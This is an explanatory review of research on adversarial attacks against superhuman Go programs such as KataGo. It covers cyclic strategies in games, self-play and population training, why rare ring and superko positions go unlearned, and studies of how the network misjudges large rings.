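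Czarnecki and colleagues built about 1,000 agents for each of several games, mostly by varying the depth of a search program and its random seed. They had the agents play each other and sorted them into *Nash clusters*. The first cluster contains every agent in the equilibrium mixture of the whole set. They removed those agents, computed a new equilibrium for the rest, and repeated this until none were left. A large cluster means that an unexploitable mixture at that level needs many different agents. The clusters were largest at intermediate skill levels and small among the strongest agents.

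Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how many opponents a learner needs. They started with a population of weak agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations kept cycling through strategies, while those above a certain size nearly always reached the strongest ones. In an artificial game built around cycles, no population size helped. They conclude that a program that starts out strong, for example because it uses search, can succeed with a simple training method such as self-play.

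Studies of human games found a similar shape. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) puts the strongest cycles between ratings of 1300 and 1700, well below professional level. Li and colleagues found the same pattern in more than 10,000 xiangqi games.

The evidence for the narrow top is weak for Go. Czarnecki and colleagues tested Go only on a 3×3 board, and even there the best play needed more than one style. Li and colleagues grouped human players by rating and used the ratings to fill in results between groups that had never met. Ratings assume that strength is transitive, so this step removes cycles from the pairings with no data. The board-game strategies in these comparisons came from people or general-purpose search programs, not from agents trained to beat one particular strong player, so they were unlikely to include a plan that nobody had tried.

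Earlier work on adversaries left this question open. Adam Gleave and colleagues (2020) attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play. Their adversaries could often win by getting the victim to make small changes to its movements. But Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that these robots performed below human level. They might have been exploitable only because they were not very good, as the spinning-top picture would predict.

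KataGo is a much harder test for that picture. It beats professionals, but it loses 97.3 per cent of games at 4,096 visits to the cyclic adversary, which amateurs can beat. In the simplest version of Czarnecki and colleagues' model, every strategy beats all those in lower layers. KataGo, the amateurs and the adversary beat each other in a cycle, so this version must place all three in the same layer.

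If KataGo always beats the amateur and the amateur always beats the adversary, someone who could enter only one of the three in a match would have to choose at random to be unexploitable within this set. In equilibrium, they would pick KataGo 34 per cent of the time, the adversary 34 per cent and the amateur 32 per cent. The cycle is large enough that KataGo gets only about a third of the weight, even though it is vastly stronger than the other two by ordinary standards.

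The cyclic attack weakens the argument that self-play is enough because cycles vanish near perfect play. Go programs had seemed close enough to perfect play for this argument to apply because they had beaten professionals, but the attack places KataGo at a level where cycles are still common. The claim that cycles vanish near perfect play could still be true, since KataGo may be very far from that level. Czarnecki and colleagues had warned that reinforcement learning can find weak, highly exploitable strategies that happen to beat the chosen opponents, and that cycles may therefore be a bigger problem for algorithms than for people.

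### Do different versions of KataGo have different holes?

If self-play were going in circles, later versions of a program would lose to attacks that earlier versions could withstand. Wang and colleagues compared three stages of KataGo's training: network 39, an early version with 6 blocks of layers; network 127, from about a quarter of the way through, with 20 blocks; and the full-strength 2022 network, with 40 blocks. All three played without search.

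Attacks that worked against one network often failed against another. While the cyclic adversary was still training against network 39, it did poorly against both later networks. The finished adversary beat the 2022 network and network 127 but did poorly against network 39. The pass adversary became even more specialised. For much of its training it won more than 90 per cent of games against both the 2022 network and network 127, but its win rate against network 127 eventually fell to about 22 per cent as it adapted to the 2022 network. Wang and colleagues conclude that different versions have their own vulnerabilities.

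Choosing between networks 127 and 2022 at random before each game, as fictitious play prescribes for old networks, would not have protected KataGo. The pass adversary beat both networks for a long time before it specialised, and the finished cyclic adversary beats both. The cyclic weakness persisted through the last three quarters of KataGo's training, while its ordinary strength kept rising.

It also seems unlikely that KataGo once knew how to defend a ring and then forgot, because Pelrine attributed network 39's better results to general caution. If KataGo never learned the defence, an average over its past versions would not contain it.

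Tseng and colleagues saw little circling even when they alternated between training attackers and defenders for nine rounds. The newest attackers could generally beat earlier defenders, and the newest defenders, with some search, could generally beat earlier attackers. The defenders had an advantage because their training data still included games from all the earlier rounds, but the attackers kept their old skills without this.

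There is better evidence of circling in xiangqi. Li and colleagues had three successive versions of an AlphaZero-style program play each other, with at least 100 games per pair. The first version beat the second in 62 per cent of games, and the second beat the third in 54 per cent. The third apparently beat the first in 63 per cent, although the paper's text names a different player. If so, the three form a cycle, but a score of 54 per cent over 100 games could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues also computed the equilibrium mixture over a longer series of versions. The mixture gave the versions almost equal weight, whereas steady progress would have put most of the weight on the newest. Some circling therefore seems likely, but the margins are small compared with the cyclic attack's near-certain wins.

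### Training against a population

*Policy-space response oracles* (PSRO) is a training method that replaces the single latest opponent with a population. It repeats four steps:

1. Every agent in the population plays every other, and the results go into a table.
2. A solver computes the equilibrium mixture of the population from this table.
3. A new agent trains against opponents drawn from that mixture, with the aim of finding a best response.
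4. The new agent joins the population.

In rock-paper-scissors, PSRO with a population of only rock first adds paper. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so it adds scissors next. With all three present, the equilibrium is to play each a third of the time. No response can gain anything against that, so PSRO stops after two additions. Fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.026 after 1,000 rounds. PSRO reaches the equilibrium faster because it can give each agent any weight, while fictitious play can only change an average slowly.

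AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, used a related method called league training. Its league included *exploiters*, agents trained to find weaknesses in the others so that the main agents could learn to fix them. The KataGo adversary also finds weaknesses, but it was introduced after KataGo's training had finished. Czarnecki and colleagues see exploiters as a way to cover the different styles at a given level of strength. They prove that if a population contains a complete Nash cluster, any agent that beats every member of the population belongs to a higher cluster. This guarantee does not hold if the population is missing a style, and nobody can tell how many styles Go has without searching the entire game.

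JiangJun, the xiangqi program of Li and colleagues, combines PSRO with AlphaZero's tree search. It draws its training opponents from the equilibrium mixture and, to save computation, drops the agent with the lowest weight whenever a new one joins. After 726,000 training steps, it won 85 per cent of games against a standard AlphaZero program that Li and colleagues rate at about the top human grade. They also trained an approximate best response to each program. The one trained against JiangJun won 8.41 per cent of its games, and the one trained against AlphaZero won 25.53 per cent. They conclude that JiangJun is much harder to exploit.

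These two percentages may not show how exploitable each agent is. An attacker can break even over the two colours by copying its victim, so a true best response never loses more games than it wins. If the attacker won only 8.41 per cent of games against JiangJun, at least 83 per cent would have to be draws for it to be a best response. Against AlphaZero, at least 49 per cent would have to be draws. Without that many draws, the attackers were weaker than their victims and had not found the best response. They trained for only about 150,000 steps, using the standard AlphaZero method. The experiment may therefore show mainly that JiangJun is stronger than AlphaZero, which its 85 per cent win rate had already established. A test comparable to the KataGo work would need an attacker that models its victim and trains against progressively stronger versions of it.

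The same difficulty would affect PSRO in Go. The method can add a cyclic attacker to the population only if step 3 finds one, and Wang and colleagues found theirs only after a long training run that used a lot of compute. A PSRO run with less compute could conclude that no better response existed and stop without fixing the hole. If it did find the attack, it would still have to train a defender that also handles other rings, and then search again. The repeated rounds of attack and defence in Go, which resemble this procedure, did not produce a defender that could withstand new attacks.

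### DeepNash

DeepNash is DeepMind's program for Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the identity of the opponent's pieces. This hidden information means a good player has to mix strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. Wang and colleagues estimate that Stratego's game tree is $10^{175}$ times the size of Go's. DeepNash learns without tree search by playing against its current self, with modified rewards. The algorithm penalizes a player for giving a move a higher probability than a fixed reference strategy does, and the opponent gains the same amount. In rock-paper-scissors, ordinary learning can make the players' strategies circle the equilibrium indefinitely, but with the penalty they settle. The algorithm then uses the resulting strategy as the new reference and repeats the process. With exact updates, the successive strategies approach an equilibrium of the original game,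 and the final strategy is the solution without averaging over earlier versions.

In practice, the updates are approximate here too. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) applied the same algorithm to Liar's Poker, a bidding game in which each player holds hidden digits, and trained attackers against fixed versions of the resulting agent. In a small three-player version, the attackers earned less as the agent improved, but they still gained about 0.25 units per round against its later versions. The third player may account for part of this gain, since the theory covers only two-player games.

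For Go, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is a likely cause of the cyclic weakness. An agent that only meets an opponent that matches its strength and evaluates positions the same way may have little reason to explore, and can get stuck with a method of judging groups that fails when they form rings. They suggest that PSRO or DeepNash might discover strategies like the cyclic attack and train them away, but they tested neither. The case for PSRO is more direct because it trains agents specifically to beat the existing ones. DeepNash's main advantage is that it stops the circling caused by hidden information, and Go has no hidden information. Its penalty could still help by keeping unusual moves from becoming too rare in training, if those moves lead to the positions the network misjudges.

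## Which positions does self-play fail to teach?

Self-play trains a network on the positions that its own games reach, in proportion to how often they reach them. If a kind of position almost never comes up, the network can misjudge it with very little increase in training loss, even though an opponent who steers towards such positions would beat the network every time.

### How training weights an error

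The AlphaZero loss measures the error on a single position. Training draws positions at random from recent self-play games, so over many steps it reduces the average

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d}\big[\ell_\theta(s)\big] = \sum_s d(s)\,\ell_\theta(s)$$

Here $\ell_\theta(s)$ is the network's loss on position $s$, and $d(s)$ is that position's share of the training data. The program's own moves determine $d$.

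Suppose that 1 position in 2,000 belongs to a rare kind, and that in all of these the value head gives the eventual winner a 1 per cent chance. Under KataGo's cross-entropy, the loss on each is $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. If the loss on all other positions averages 0.5, the overall average is

$$\frac{1999 \times 0.5 + 4.6}{2000} \approx 0.5021$$

If the network then learns to give the winner a 90 per cent chance in the rare positions, its loss on them drops to about 0.1 and its overall average loss drops to 0.4998. Correcting this disastrous error reduces the overall average by less than half a per cent. Lowering the average loss on the common positions from 0.5 to about 0.498 would reduce it just as much.

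A kind of position that occurs once in 2,000 positions would still have appeared about 1.4 million times in the roughly 2.9 billion positions that the 2022 KataGo network trained on. But the value head learns less from these examples than their number suggests, because all the positions from one game share a single result. That result can also be misleading. Suppose Black could capture a large white group, but the network rates the group as safe, so Black doesn't try. If White then wins, training on that result reinforces the wrong estimate.

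### Why both players avoid the same lines

A position arises in self-play only if both players choose the moves that lead to it. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of those moves, so it shrinks quickly when a plan needs several moves that the network rates as poor. If the program plays each of these moves with a probability of 2 per cent, a plan that needs three of them would come up about 460 times in KataGo's 57 million self-play games, and a plan that needs five would probably never occur.

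Real plans are more flexible than this, since the moves can come in different orders and places. But the cyclic attack needs far more than five unusual moves. In self-play, the same network chooses moves for both sides and rates the attack's moves as losing, so neither side tries the attack or practices defending against it.

AlphaZero adds randomness to its games to widen their range. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, examine how far this reaches. One source is the noise in the priors at the root of each search:

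$$P(a) = (1-\varepsilon)\,p_a + \varepsilon\, n_a$$

where $p_a$ is the policy head's probability for move $a$ and $n_a$ is the move's share of the noise. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, a move with a prior of 0.1 per cent that happens to receive 20 per cent of the noise ends up with a prior of about 5 per cent. The search will then examine it. But the value head evaluates what follows, and if it rates the resulting positions as bad, the search turns to other moves. Noise can therefore rescue a good move whose prior is too low, but it does little when the value head is wrong. It also acts on one turn at a time, so a plan that needs ten unusual moves needs ten lucky draws.

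The other source of randomness is the choice of move. In Trudeau and Bowling's version of AlphaZero, the program picks moves at random only at the start of a game, then always plays the most visited move. In Connect Four, where the random phase lasted ten moves, the number of different positions reached at each depth grew much more slowly from the tenth move on. A longer random phase would cover more positions, but it would also add mistakes to the games and so train the value head on the results of weaker play.

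KataGo varies its games more than AlphaZero does. It samples the first few moves directly from the policy head, and it sometimes returns to a position from an earlier game and tries a different move. It also plays some games with handicap stones or an unusual komi. These changes give it practice in one-sided games and unusual openings. But the games still start from positions that its own play produces or nearly produces, and adding one odd move to a normal game doesn't create a half-surrounded ring.

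### Starting games from an archive

Trudeau and Bowling's method, Go-Exploit, keeps an archive of positions and starts some self-play games from the opening position and the rest from a random position in the archive. One version stores positions from earlier games. Another stores positions that the search examined, including many that no game reached. The search relies on the value head's estimates for such positions, but ordinary self-play seldom checks those estimates.

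Trudeau and Bowling tested Go-Exploit in Connect Four and in Go on a 9×9 board. At the end of training, its variants won 59 to 64 per cent of games against AlphaZero in Connect Four and 64 to 67 per cent in Go. Trudeau and Bowling also measured how well each program's value head predicted the results of its own games. The table gives the mean squared error of these predictions, with Go-Exploit's shown as a range over four variants.

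| Game and type of position | AlphaZero | Go-Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Connect Four, positions in the game | 0.196 | 0.151–0.170 |
| Connect Four, positions in the search | 0.161 | 0.108–0.136 |
| 9×9 Go, positions in the game | 0.293 | 0.214–0.241 |
| 9×9 Go, positions in the search | 0.244 | 0.165–0.179 |

All the test games began from the normal starting position, as AlphaZero's training games did. Go-Exploit began some of its training games from other positions and still made better predictions than AlphaZero. Wider coverage of positions may not be the only reason. Games that start in the middle are shorter, so in 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit finished about 147 games per training step, compared with AlphaZero's 75, which gave its value head more independent results to learn from.

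In Connect Four, Trudeau and Bowling also tested AlphaZero with KataGo's method of varying its games. AlphaZero learned slightly faster with this method than without it, but much more slowly than with Go-Exploit. This suggests that KataGo's varied starts miss many useful positions, at least in a small game.

None of these tests involved an adversary, so they don't show that Go-Exploit closes any holes. Its archive also contains only positions that the agent played or its search considered. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) criticises Go-Exploit for choosing among these positions uniformly and proposes to guide the choice by regret, a measure of how much better an agent could have done. If the agent estimates regret from its own games, it will still miss mistakes that neither side punishes.

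### How rare are vulnerable rings?

The cyclic attack depends on a large ring of stones that is not already safe for some other reason. Wu estimates that such rings arise naturally in less than 0.1 per cent of games, because a notable case comes up in professional play only every few years and is usually reported in Go news. Small rings are very common, since any group that surrounds a single empty point to make an eye contains one, and the network learns to handle these early.

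If the same rate held in self-play, fewer than 57,000 of the 57 million games behind the 2022 network would have contained such a ring. If the ring stayed on the board for a fifth of each of these games, fewer than 1 position in 5,000 would contain one. The true number could differ a lot, because KataGo plays differently from human professionals and Wu did not count how many of its games contained rings.

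After the attack became known, KataGo's training run started some self-play games with rings already on the board. These made up 0.08 per cent of games in December 2022, according to Tseng and colleagues, and later a few tenths of a per cent. Within two months, Wu saw the network's move probabilities and winning estimates change dramatically for many of these positions, and they were still improving. He concluded that rings must previously have been much rarer than a few tenths of a per cent, or the network would already have learned from them.

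This is good evidence that the earlier data held too few useful examples, but it doesn't give a precise frequency. The added positions were better examples as well as more frequent ones. People wrote them by hand from the adversary's strategy, so the ring was in real danger and its fate could decide the game. A ring in an ordinary game may never come under attack. (Whether the extra training actually protects KataGo is a separate question, which the discussion of defences takes up.)

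### Lack of data or lack of capacity?

A network might also misjudge a position because it is too small, or because its design cannot represent the right answer. A measurement by Wang and colleagues makes this unlikely for the pass attack. They compared the score predictions of KataGo and the adversary at the adversary's second-to-last move. KataGo's mean squared error was 49,742, or a typical error of about 223 points on a board with 361 intersections. The adversary's was 3.18, or a typical error of less than two points.

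The adversary's much smaller network trained on only about 92,000 games, so a small fraction of KataGo's size and data is enough to learn to score these positions, provided that the data contain them. The adversary's network specialises in such games, while KataGo's has to handle every other kind as well, but KataGo's is so much larger that limited capacity seems an unlikely explanation.

The failure of an earlier KataGo network supports Wang and colleagues' conjecture that the games were too unfamiliar. Playing without search, Network 127 lost every game to a program that played random legal moves. When Wang and colleagues added the rule against early passing, the random player won no games. KataGo's training had begun with random play, but by the time of Network 127 its opponent was a copy of a strong network, which would never scatter stones as the random player did. The 2022 network did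 better against the random player, so further self-play had partly corrected the weakness.

### The gift attack

The *gift attack* exploits a common shape that is dangerous only in rare circumstances. Tseng and colleagues found it by training an adversary against KataGo's strongest network of December 2023, which had already received a year of extra training on rings. To encourage a new kind of attack, they started from an early version of the cyclic adversary that did not yet rely on rings. With 6 per cent of the victim's training compute, the new adversary won 91 per cent of games against KataGo at 512 visits per move.

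The attack depends on an exchange that Go players call *sending two, returning one*. In its simplest form, it takes place on three points in a row, with a white stone in the middle and both ends empty. White adds a second stone at the left end. Black plays at the right end and captures both. White would then like to play in the middle again and capture Black's new stone.

| Stage | Left | Middle | Right | Next to move |
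|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | empty | White | empty | White |
| White adds a stone | White | White | empty | Black |
| Black captures two stones | empty | empty | Black | White |
| White recaptures one stone | empty | White | empty | Black |

The last row has the same stones as the first. Under *positional superko*, which forbids any repetition of the board, White may not make the final move. *Situational superko* forbids repeating a board position only when the same player is to move, so White may recapture. The basic ko rule also allows the recapture, because Black has captured two stones rather than one.

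If White can recapture, the exchange is harmless. The board returns to its earlier position with Black to move, so White has in effect passed. If White cannot recapture, Black fills the middle point and keeps the left one as an eye. If Black has a large group with one eye, this second eye saves it.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo plays White. By move 24, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at 98 per cent. The adversary then places stones inside KataGo's territory, notably at moves 117 and 127. With correct play, KataGo would eventually capture them. At move 206, KataGo offers two stones for the first time, and it does so repeatedly over the following moves, though these sacrifices do no damage at this stage.

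At move 263, the adversary makes an eye at the top of the board, so another gift there would save its group. KataGo makes one at move 344. The adversary captures the two stones at move 345, superko stops KataGo from recapturing, and the adversary completes its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seems to be ahead, but it makes the same mistake on the left side at move 366, and the adversary wins by 10.5 points.

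As with an ordinary ko, a player can sometimes get around superko by first making a threat elsewhere, so the attacker has to leave few such threats. Pelrine took care to do this when he carried out the attack by hand, and he beat KataGo when it played without search. His attempts against KataGo at 256 and 512 visits failed because it did not offer the gift, even though he had set up the right shapes.

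Tseng and colleagues find the gift strange because KataGo trained with superko rules and its network receives an input that marks the moves those rules forbid. But that input covers only the current position. When White adds the second stone, the recapture is still two moves away, so superko does not forbid anything yet. To avoid the mistake, the network has to infer from the shape and the rules that the recapture will be illegal.

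Wu tested whether the network uses the superko rule by comparing its raw outputs in these positions under different superko rules. The outputs did not change. The network takes the rule as an input but does not use it in these positions, where the rule decides the game. Wu notes that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9 per cent of positions. Similar shapes come up fairly often in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes the exchange harmless. His best guess is that the network has learned to treat the shape as harmless everywhere.

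Training would leave this uncorrected because the loss weights positions by how often they occur. Suppose the shape appears in 1 position in 100, and superko matters in 1 in 1,000 of those. Learning the exception would then improve 1 position in 100,000. If the loss on that position fell from 4.6 to 0.1, the average loss would fall by only 0.000045. Self-play also doesn't discourage the gift in other positions, because it is no worse than a pass when White can recapture.

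### Should a good learner generalise anyway?

KataGo copes well with new positions in ordinary games, but it still misjudges some rare ones, such as those the cyclic attack creates. People who know how capture works can understand these positions, and Tseng and colleagues observe that it is easy to tell novices how to defend against the attack.

A network generalises from its training positions, but those positions may not determine which rule it learns. For example, the rules "this exchange is harmless" and "this exchange is harmless unless superko forbids the recapture" give the same answer in nearly every training position, so they have nearly the same loss, and training can settle on the simpler one. The network will then apply that rule with full confidence in the rare positions where superko does forbid the recapture.

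Experiments in smaller games show that AlphaZero programs do worse on rare positions even when those positions are easy. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often each position appeared in the training games of programs for Connect Four and Pentago, another game about making lines. The counts follow *Zipf's law*. If $n$ is a position's rank, with the most common position ranked first, its frequency is roughly

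$$S(n) \propto \frac{1}{n^{\alpha}}$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.8 and 1. With $\alpha = 1$ and a million different positions, the 1,000 most common would make up about half the data, and the rarer half of the positions only about 5 per cent. Random play produces nearly the same pattern, so it comes mainly from the branching of the game tree, not from the program's skill.

Neumann and Gros then used an exact solver to check the value head's estimates in Connect Four. The error tended to increase as positions became rarer, even though rare positions were much easier for a conventional search program to solve, because they usually come late in the game and leave less to calculate. Larger networks made smaller errors overall, but they too did worse on rare positions.

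In Oware and Checkers, increasing the network's size eventually made it a weaker player. Many different games lead to the same few endings, so some late positions are unusually common. The larger networks got better at these endings but worse at early positions that matter more for winning. Neumann and Gros suggest that the networks' capacity went to the endings because they were so frequent. They also cite an experiment by Ruoss and colleagues, who trained a chess network on positions from human games. The network solved more puzzles when training sampled all distinct positions equally than when it sampled them by how often they occurred.

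These results concern exact positions. On a full Go board, exact positions rarely repeat after the opening, so the frequency of shapes and situations matters instead. Nobody has a natural way to list them all, which makes it hard to measure what a Go program has missed.

A solver can also test a program on positions from outside its own games. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* reports that AlphaZero chose a best move on 78.5 per cent of turns in its own Connect Four games, but in only 33 of 56 positions (59 per cent) reached by random moves. In Chomp, where players take turns removing parts of a rectangular grid and try not to take a poisoned corner, the figures were 61 per cent in its own games and 50 per cent in random positions on one board, and 47 and 40 per cent on another. The Chomp tests used only about 35 random positions each, so those differences could be due to chance. Random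 positions may also be harder.

Brent Kong and colleagues, who ran these tests, then added the solver's best moves as an extra training target and left the search unchanged. On the larger Chomp board, ordinary AlphaZero had played no perfect games in 60. With the extra target, all 60 were perfect, and the score on random positions rose from 14 to 29 out of 35. In Connect Four, the random-position score rose from 33 to 43 out of 56. The networks could therefore represent much better play than they had learned from self-play.

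Even a good learner may need more than a few examples of rings. Wu notes that fights around them vary in many ways, including the size of the ring, whether it has an eye, how many liberties each group has, and whether the group inside is alive. Normal Go varies similarly, but self-play explores it thoroughly, and what the network learns there does not seem to carry over to rings. Networks trained on many ring positions still lost to new variants of the attack, so the shortage of examples cannot be the whole explanation.

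## Why does the network misjudge groups that form a ring?

The shortage of examples explains how an error about rings could survive training, but not why KataGo is almost certain that a doomed ring is safe. Wu's explanation starts from how a convolutional network moves information across the board. He thinks the network learned a method of counting liberties that works for nearly every group but greatly overcounts them when a group forms a ring.

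### How information crosses the board

At every layer, the network holds a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each point of the board. A 3×3 convolution computes a point's next activations from the current ones at that point and its eight neighbours:

$$h^{(k+1)}(x,y) = \phi\Big(b + \sum_{i=-1}^{1}\sum_{j=-1}^{1} W_{ij}\,h^{(k)}(x+i,\,y+j)\Big)$$

Here $h^{(k)}(x,y)$ is the list of activations at point $(x,y)$ after layer $k$, and $\phi$ is a simple function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts the weights $W_{ij}$ and the constants $b$. Each layer has its own weights and uses the same ones at every point.

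One layer therefore moves information by one point. After $k$ layers, a point's activations can depend on a square $2k+1$ points wide centered on it, so a stone on the left edge of a 19×19 board cannot affect the right edge before layer 18. KataGo's global pooling carries information across the board sooner, but only as averages and maxima. The 2022 network has 40 blocks of layers, enough for information to cross the board at least twice.

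Wu compares the process to a "game of telephone". Information reaches a distant point only if dozens of layers in a row pass it on, and the network must learn each step separately because the layers do not share weights.

### Counting liberties by passing totals

The network has to build its count of a group's liberties from neighbouring points, whereas a person can trace the group with a finger. Wu describes a simple counting method that training could easily find. Some activations carry running totals along the connected stones, with a separate total for each direction. If a total of 3 arrives at a stone from the east and the stone has one liberty of its own, a total of 4 continues to the west. The totals do not pass through enemy stones.

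Take four linked stones, A, B, C and D, which have 1, 0, 2 and 1 liberties. Assume that no two stones share a liberty, so the group has four. If the stones form a line, the total travelling right is 1 when it leaves A, still 1 when it leaves B, and 3 when it leaves C. The total travelling left is 1 when it leaves D, 3 when it leaves C, and still 3 when it leaves B. Each stone adds its own liberties to the totals that reach it:

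| Stone | From the left | Own liberties | From the right | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |

The method gives the right answer for every stone. It also works for groups with branches, as long as no branch leads back to where it started.

If D is also joined to A, the four stones form a ring, and the totals no longer have an end at which to stop. After two steps, C's two liberties have reached A from both directions, so A's sum includes them twice. The next table compares A's sum in the line and in the ring.

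| Steps | A's sum in the line | A's sum in the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 9 |
| 8 | 4 | 17 |

Each full lap adds another four liberties from each direction, although the group still has only four. A network that relied on this sum would rate the ring as very safe whether or not it was.

In Go, four stones can form a closed loop only as a solid 2×2 block, so it is better to think of A, B, C and D as the sides of a much larger ring. A square ring with seven stones on each side contains 24 stones. A total that moves one stone per layer needs 24 layers to go all the way round, and the 2022 network has more than 24, so the total can start going round again.

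Stopping the totals after a fixed number of steps would not solve the problem. In a line of 30 stones, a liberty at one end needs 29 steps to reach the other. In a ring of 24 stones, the totals from the two directions begin to overlap after 12. A cut-off late enough for the long line is therefore too late for the ring. To count both correctly, the network would need to track what each total already includes, such as which liberties or which part of the ring. Wu expects this to use more of the network's capacity and to be harder to learn, and large rings are too rare in self-play to make it worthwhile. Small rings cause no trouble because a few layers can cover the whole shape.

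Wu was more than 70 per cent confident that convolution and scarce data together are the main reason for the error, even if the network's actual calculation differs from his sketch.

KataGo's input features mark every stone in a group that has one, two or three liberties, so the network does not need to count a ring's liberties once it has three or fewer. Yet KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning often stays high until one move before the ring is captured. This is hard to explain under the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which the network only miscounts liberties. Either the inflated count outweighs the marks, or the network also misjudges something else, such as whether the ring has eyes.

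### Breaking the ring

One participant in the discussion with Wu doubted that rings could fully explain the errors. The ring in a cyclic attack shares some of its liberties with the enemy group inside it, and KataGo solves simpler problems with such interior liberties. Wu replied that this supports his view, since interior liberties cause trouble only when a large ring is present.

Wu had also edited positions to separate the two features. In the original positions, a ring surrounds an enemy group and the network misjudges the ring. Wu broke the ring with a *crosscut*, a 2×2 square with black stones on one diagonal and white stones on the other, so that neither colour connects there. The enemy group still could not get out, but the stones around it no longer formed a closed loop. The misjudgement consistently disappeared, whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and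 the group inside.

Wang and colleagues made even smaller changes. In a position from a real game that one of them played against KataGo, they swapped the colour of a single stone. This changed the score by at most one point and did not affect the winner, the best next moves, or any group's liberties or prospects. In a simpler position they built by hand, they swapped the colours of two adjacent stones, which left the score unchanged too. In both cases, many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the complete ring and the broken ring very differently.

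These tests are good evidence that the ring itself causes the error. A general weakness at judging large groups or capturing races would affect both positions in a pair, because the group is just as large and short of liberties after the change. The tests do not show that the network miscounts liberties, since any faulty method that reacts to closed loops would give the same result.

It is also unclear how complete a ring has to be. Pelrine thinks the network probably still treats a group as a ring when one stone is missing, and KataGo misjudged such a position in the annotated game. Totals could pass across the gap if the network had learned, as strong players do, to treat stones as connected whenever the opponent can't separate them. If totals passed only between touching stones, the gap should stop them. Later attacks fit the idea that totals can cross gaps. One adversary regularly builds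 rings that include *bamboo joints*, two pairs of stones separated by a one-point gap, which the opponent can't cut because there are two ways to connect them.

### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues then looked for where in the network's calculation a ring starts to matter. The activations in each layer of the 2022 network form 256 *channels*, each a 19×19 grid with one number per point on the board. The researchers ran the network without search on a position with a ring and on a nearly identical position with no ring, then subtracted one set of activations from the other.

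At layer 25, the two sets were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly at every point of the board, not just around the ring. The differences were clearest in channels M4 and K15. The table shows how these two channels changed in each of the four pairs of positions.

| Source of the position | Change | The ring | Difference in M4 and K15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | Swap the colours of two adjacent stones | Dead | Strong |
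| Author's game against KataGo | Swap the colour of one stone | Dead | Strong |
| Adversary's game against KataGo | Move one stone by a point | Alive | Visible but fainter |
| Same game, with the ring already broken | Move one stone | None | Nothing unusual |

The last pair is a control, showing that the channels do not react to every one-stone change. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difference is fainter for the living ring because that group really is safe, so the illusion adds less.

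Wang and colleagues also gave the same ring to the 2022 network and to a later KataGo network that had trained on ring positions. The two networks' activations differed most in channels M4 and K15, much as the 2022 network's own activations had when it was given a ring and a broken ring. Training on rings had apparently changed how the network responds to them at this stage of its calculation.

M4 and K15 may still be a symptom of an earlier error. When Wang and colleagues compared nine successive versions of the network, the newest began to differ from the 2022 version after about layer 11. The gap became pronounced around layer 16 and especially at layers 21 and 22. Versions that had trained for a similar time without ring positions stayed much closer to the 2022 network. A change across the whole board also looks more like a finished evaluation than a count in progress, since running totals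 should differ mainly along the ring. Earlier layers may misjudge the ring, and global pooling may then spread that error to every point.

The analysis compares activations in four pairs of positions without altering them. Wang and colleagues propose intervening on channels M4 and K15. If changing them corrected the network's evaluation of a ring, that would show that the error passes through them. Researchers could test the counting hypothesis itself by training a network with the exact number of liberties of every group as an input. If miscounting is the cause, the error should largely disappear.

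Other attempts to look inside Go programs have not explained the error. Haoxing Du, who had studied Leela Zero's policy network, thought it would probably not be hard to get a rough idea of why the attack works. She also said that one group had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but had not got very far. No later study appears to have traced KataGo's calculation further.

### A Go program without convolution

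Wu also ran Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo (another independent replication of AlphaZero) on test positions by hand, and all three badly misjudged the rings. They all use convolutional networks and learned by AlphaZero-style self-play, so we can't tell from their shared error which of the two is responsible. Wu had no idea whether a different kind of network would do better.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by replacing KataGo's convolutional layers with a *vision transformer*, a network that needs no chain of neighbours to carry information. It divides the board into patches of 2×2 points, which gives 100 patches once a 19×19 board has been padded to 20×20. In each layer, every patch receives a weighted average of information from all the patches:

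$$u_i = \sum_{j} a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The network computes three lists of numbers, $q$, $k$ and $v$, from each patch's contents, where $q$ and $k$ have length $d$. If $q_i$ and $k_j$ match well, much of patch $i$'s new information $u_i$ comes from patch $j$, however far apart the two are. Two stones on opposite sides of a ring can therefore affect each other in a single layer.

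The program kept KataGo's inputs and output layers and learned only from self-play. Training progressed from a 4-layer transformer to an 8-layer one and then a 16-layer one, with each larger network first trained on games played by the smaller ones. The 16-layer network took 563 days of computation on a V100 GPU. It learned more slowly than a convolutional network and was weaker for the same amount of computation, so it needed a lot of search to reach a high level. At 65,536 visits per move, Tseng and colleagues estimate its Elo rating at 3974, slightly above the highest rating any human had achieved.

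The program also won two of three games against professionals. It lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger, a very complicated corner opening that early versions of KataGo also got wrong. KataGo's developers had fixed this by adding positions from the opening to its training, but the transformer was not trained on those positions and had a similar weakness.

The cyclic attack still worked against the transformer. The original cyclic adversary won 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits without further training. Tseng and colleagues then continued its training against the transformer for 409 GPU-days, after which it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits.

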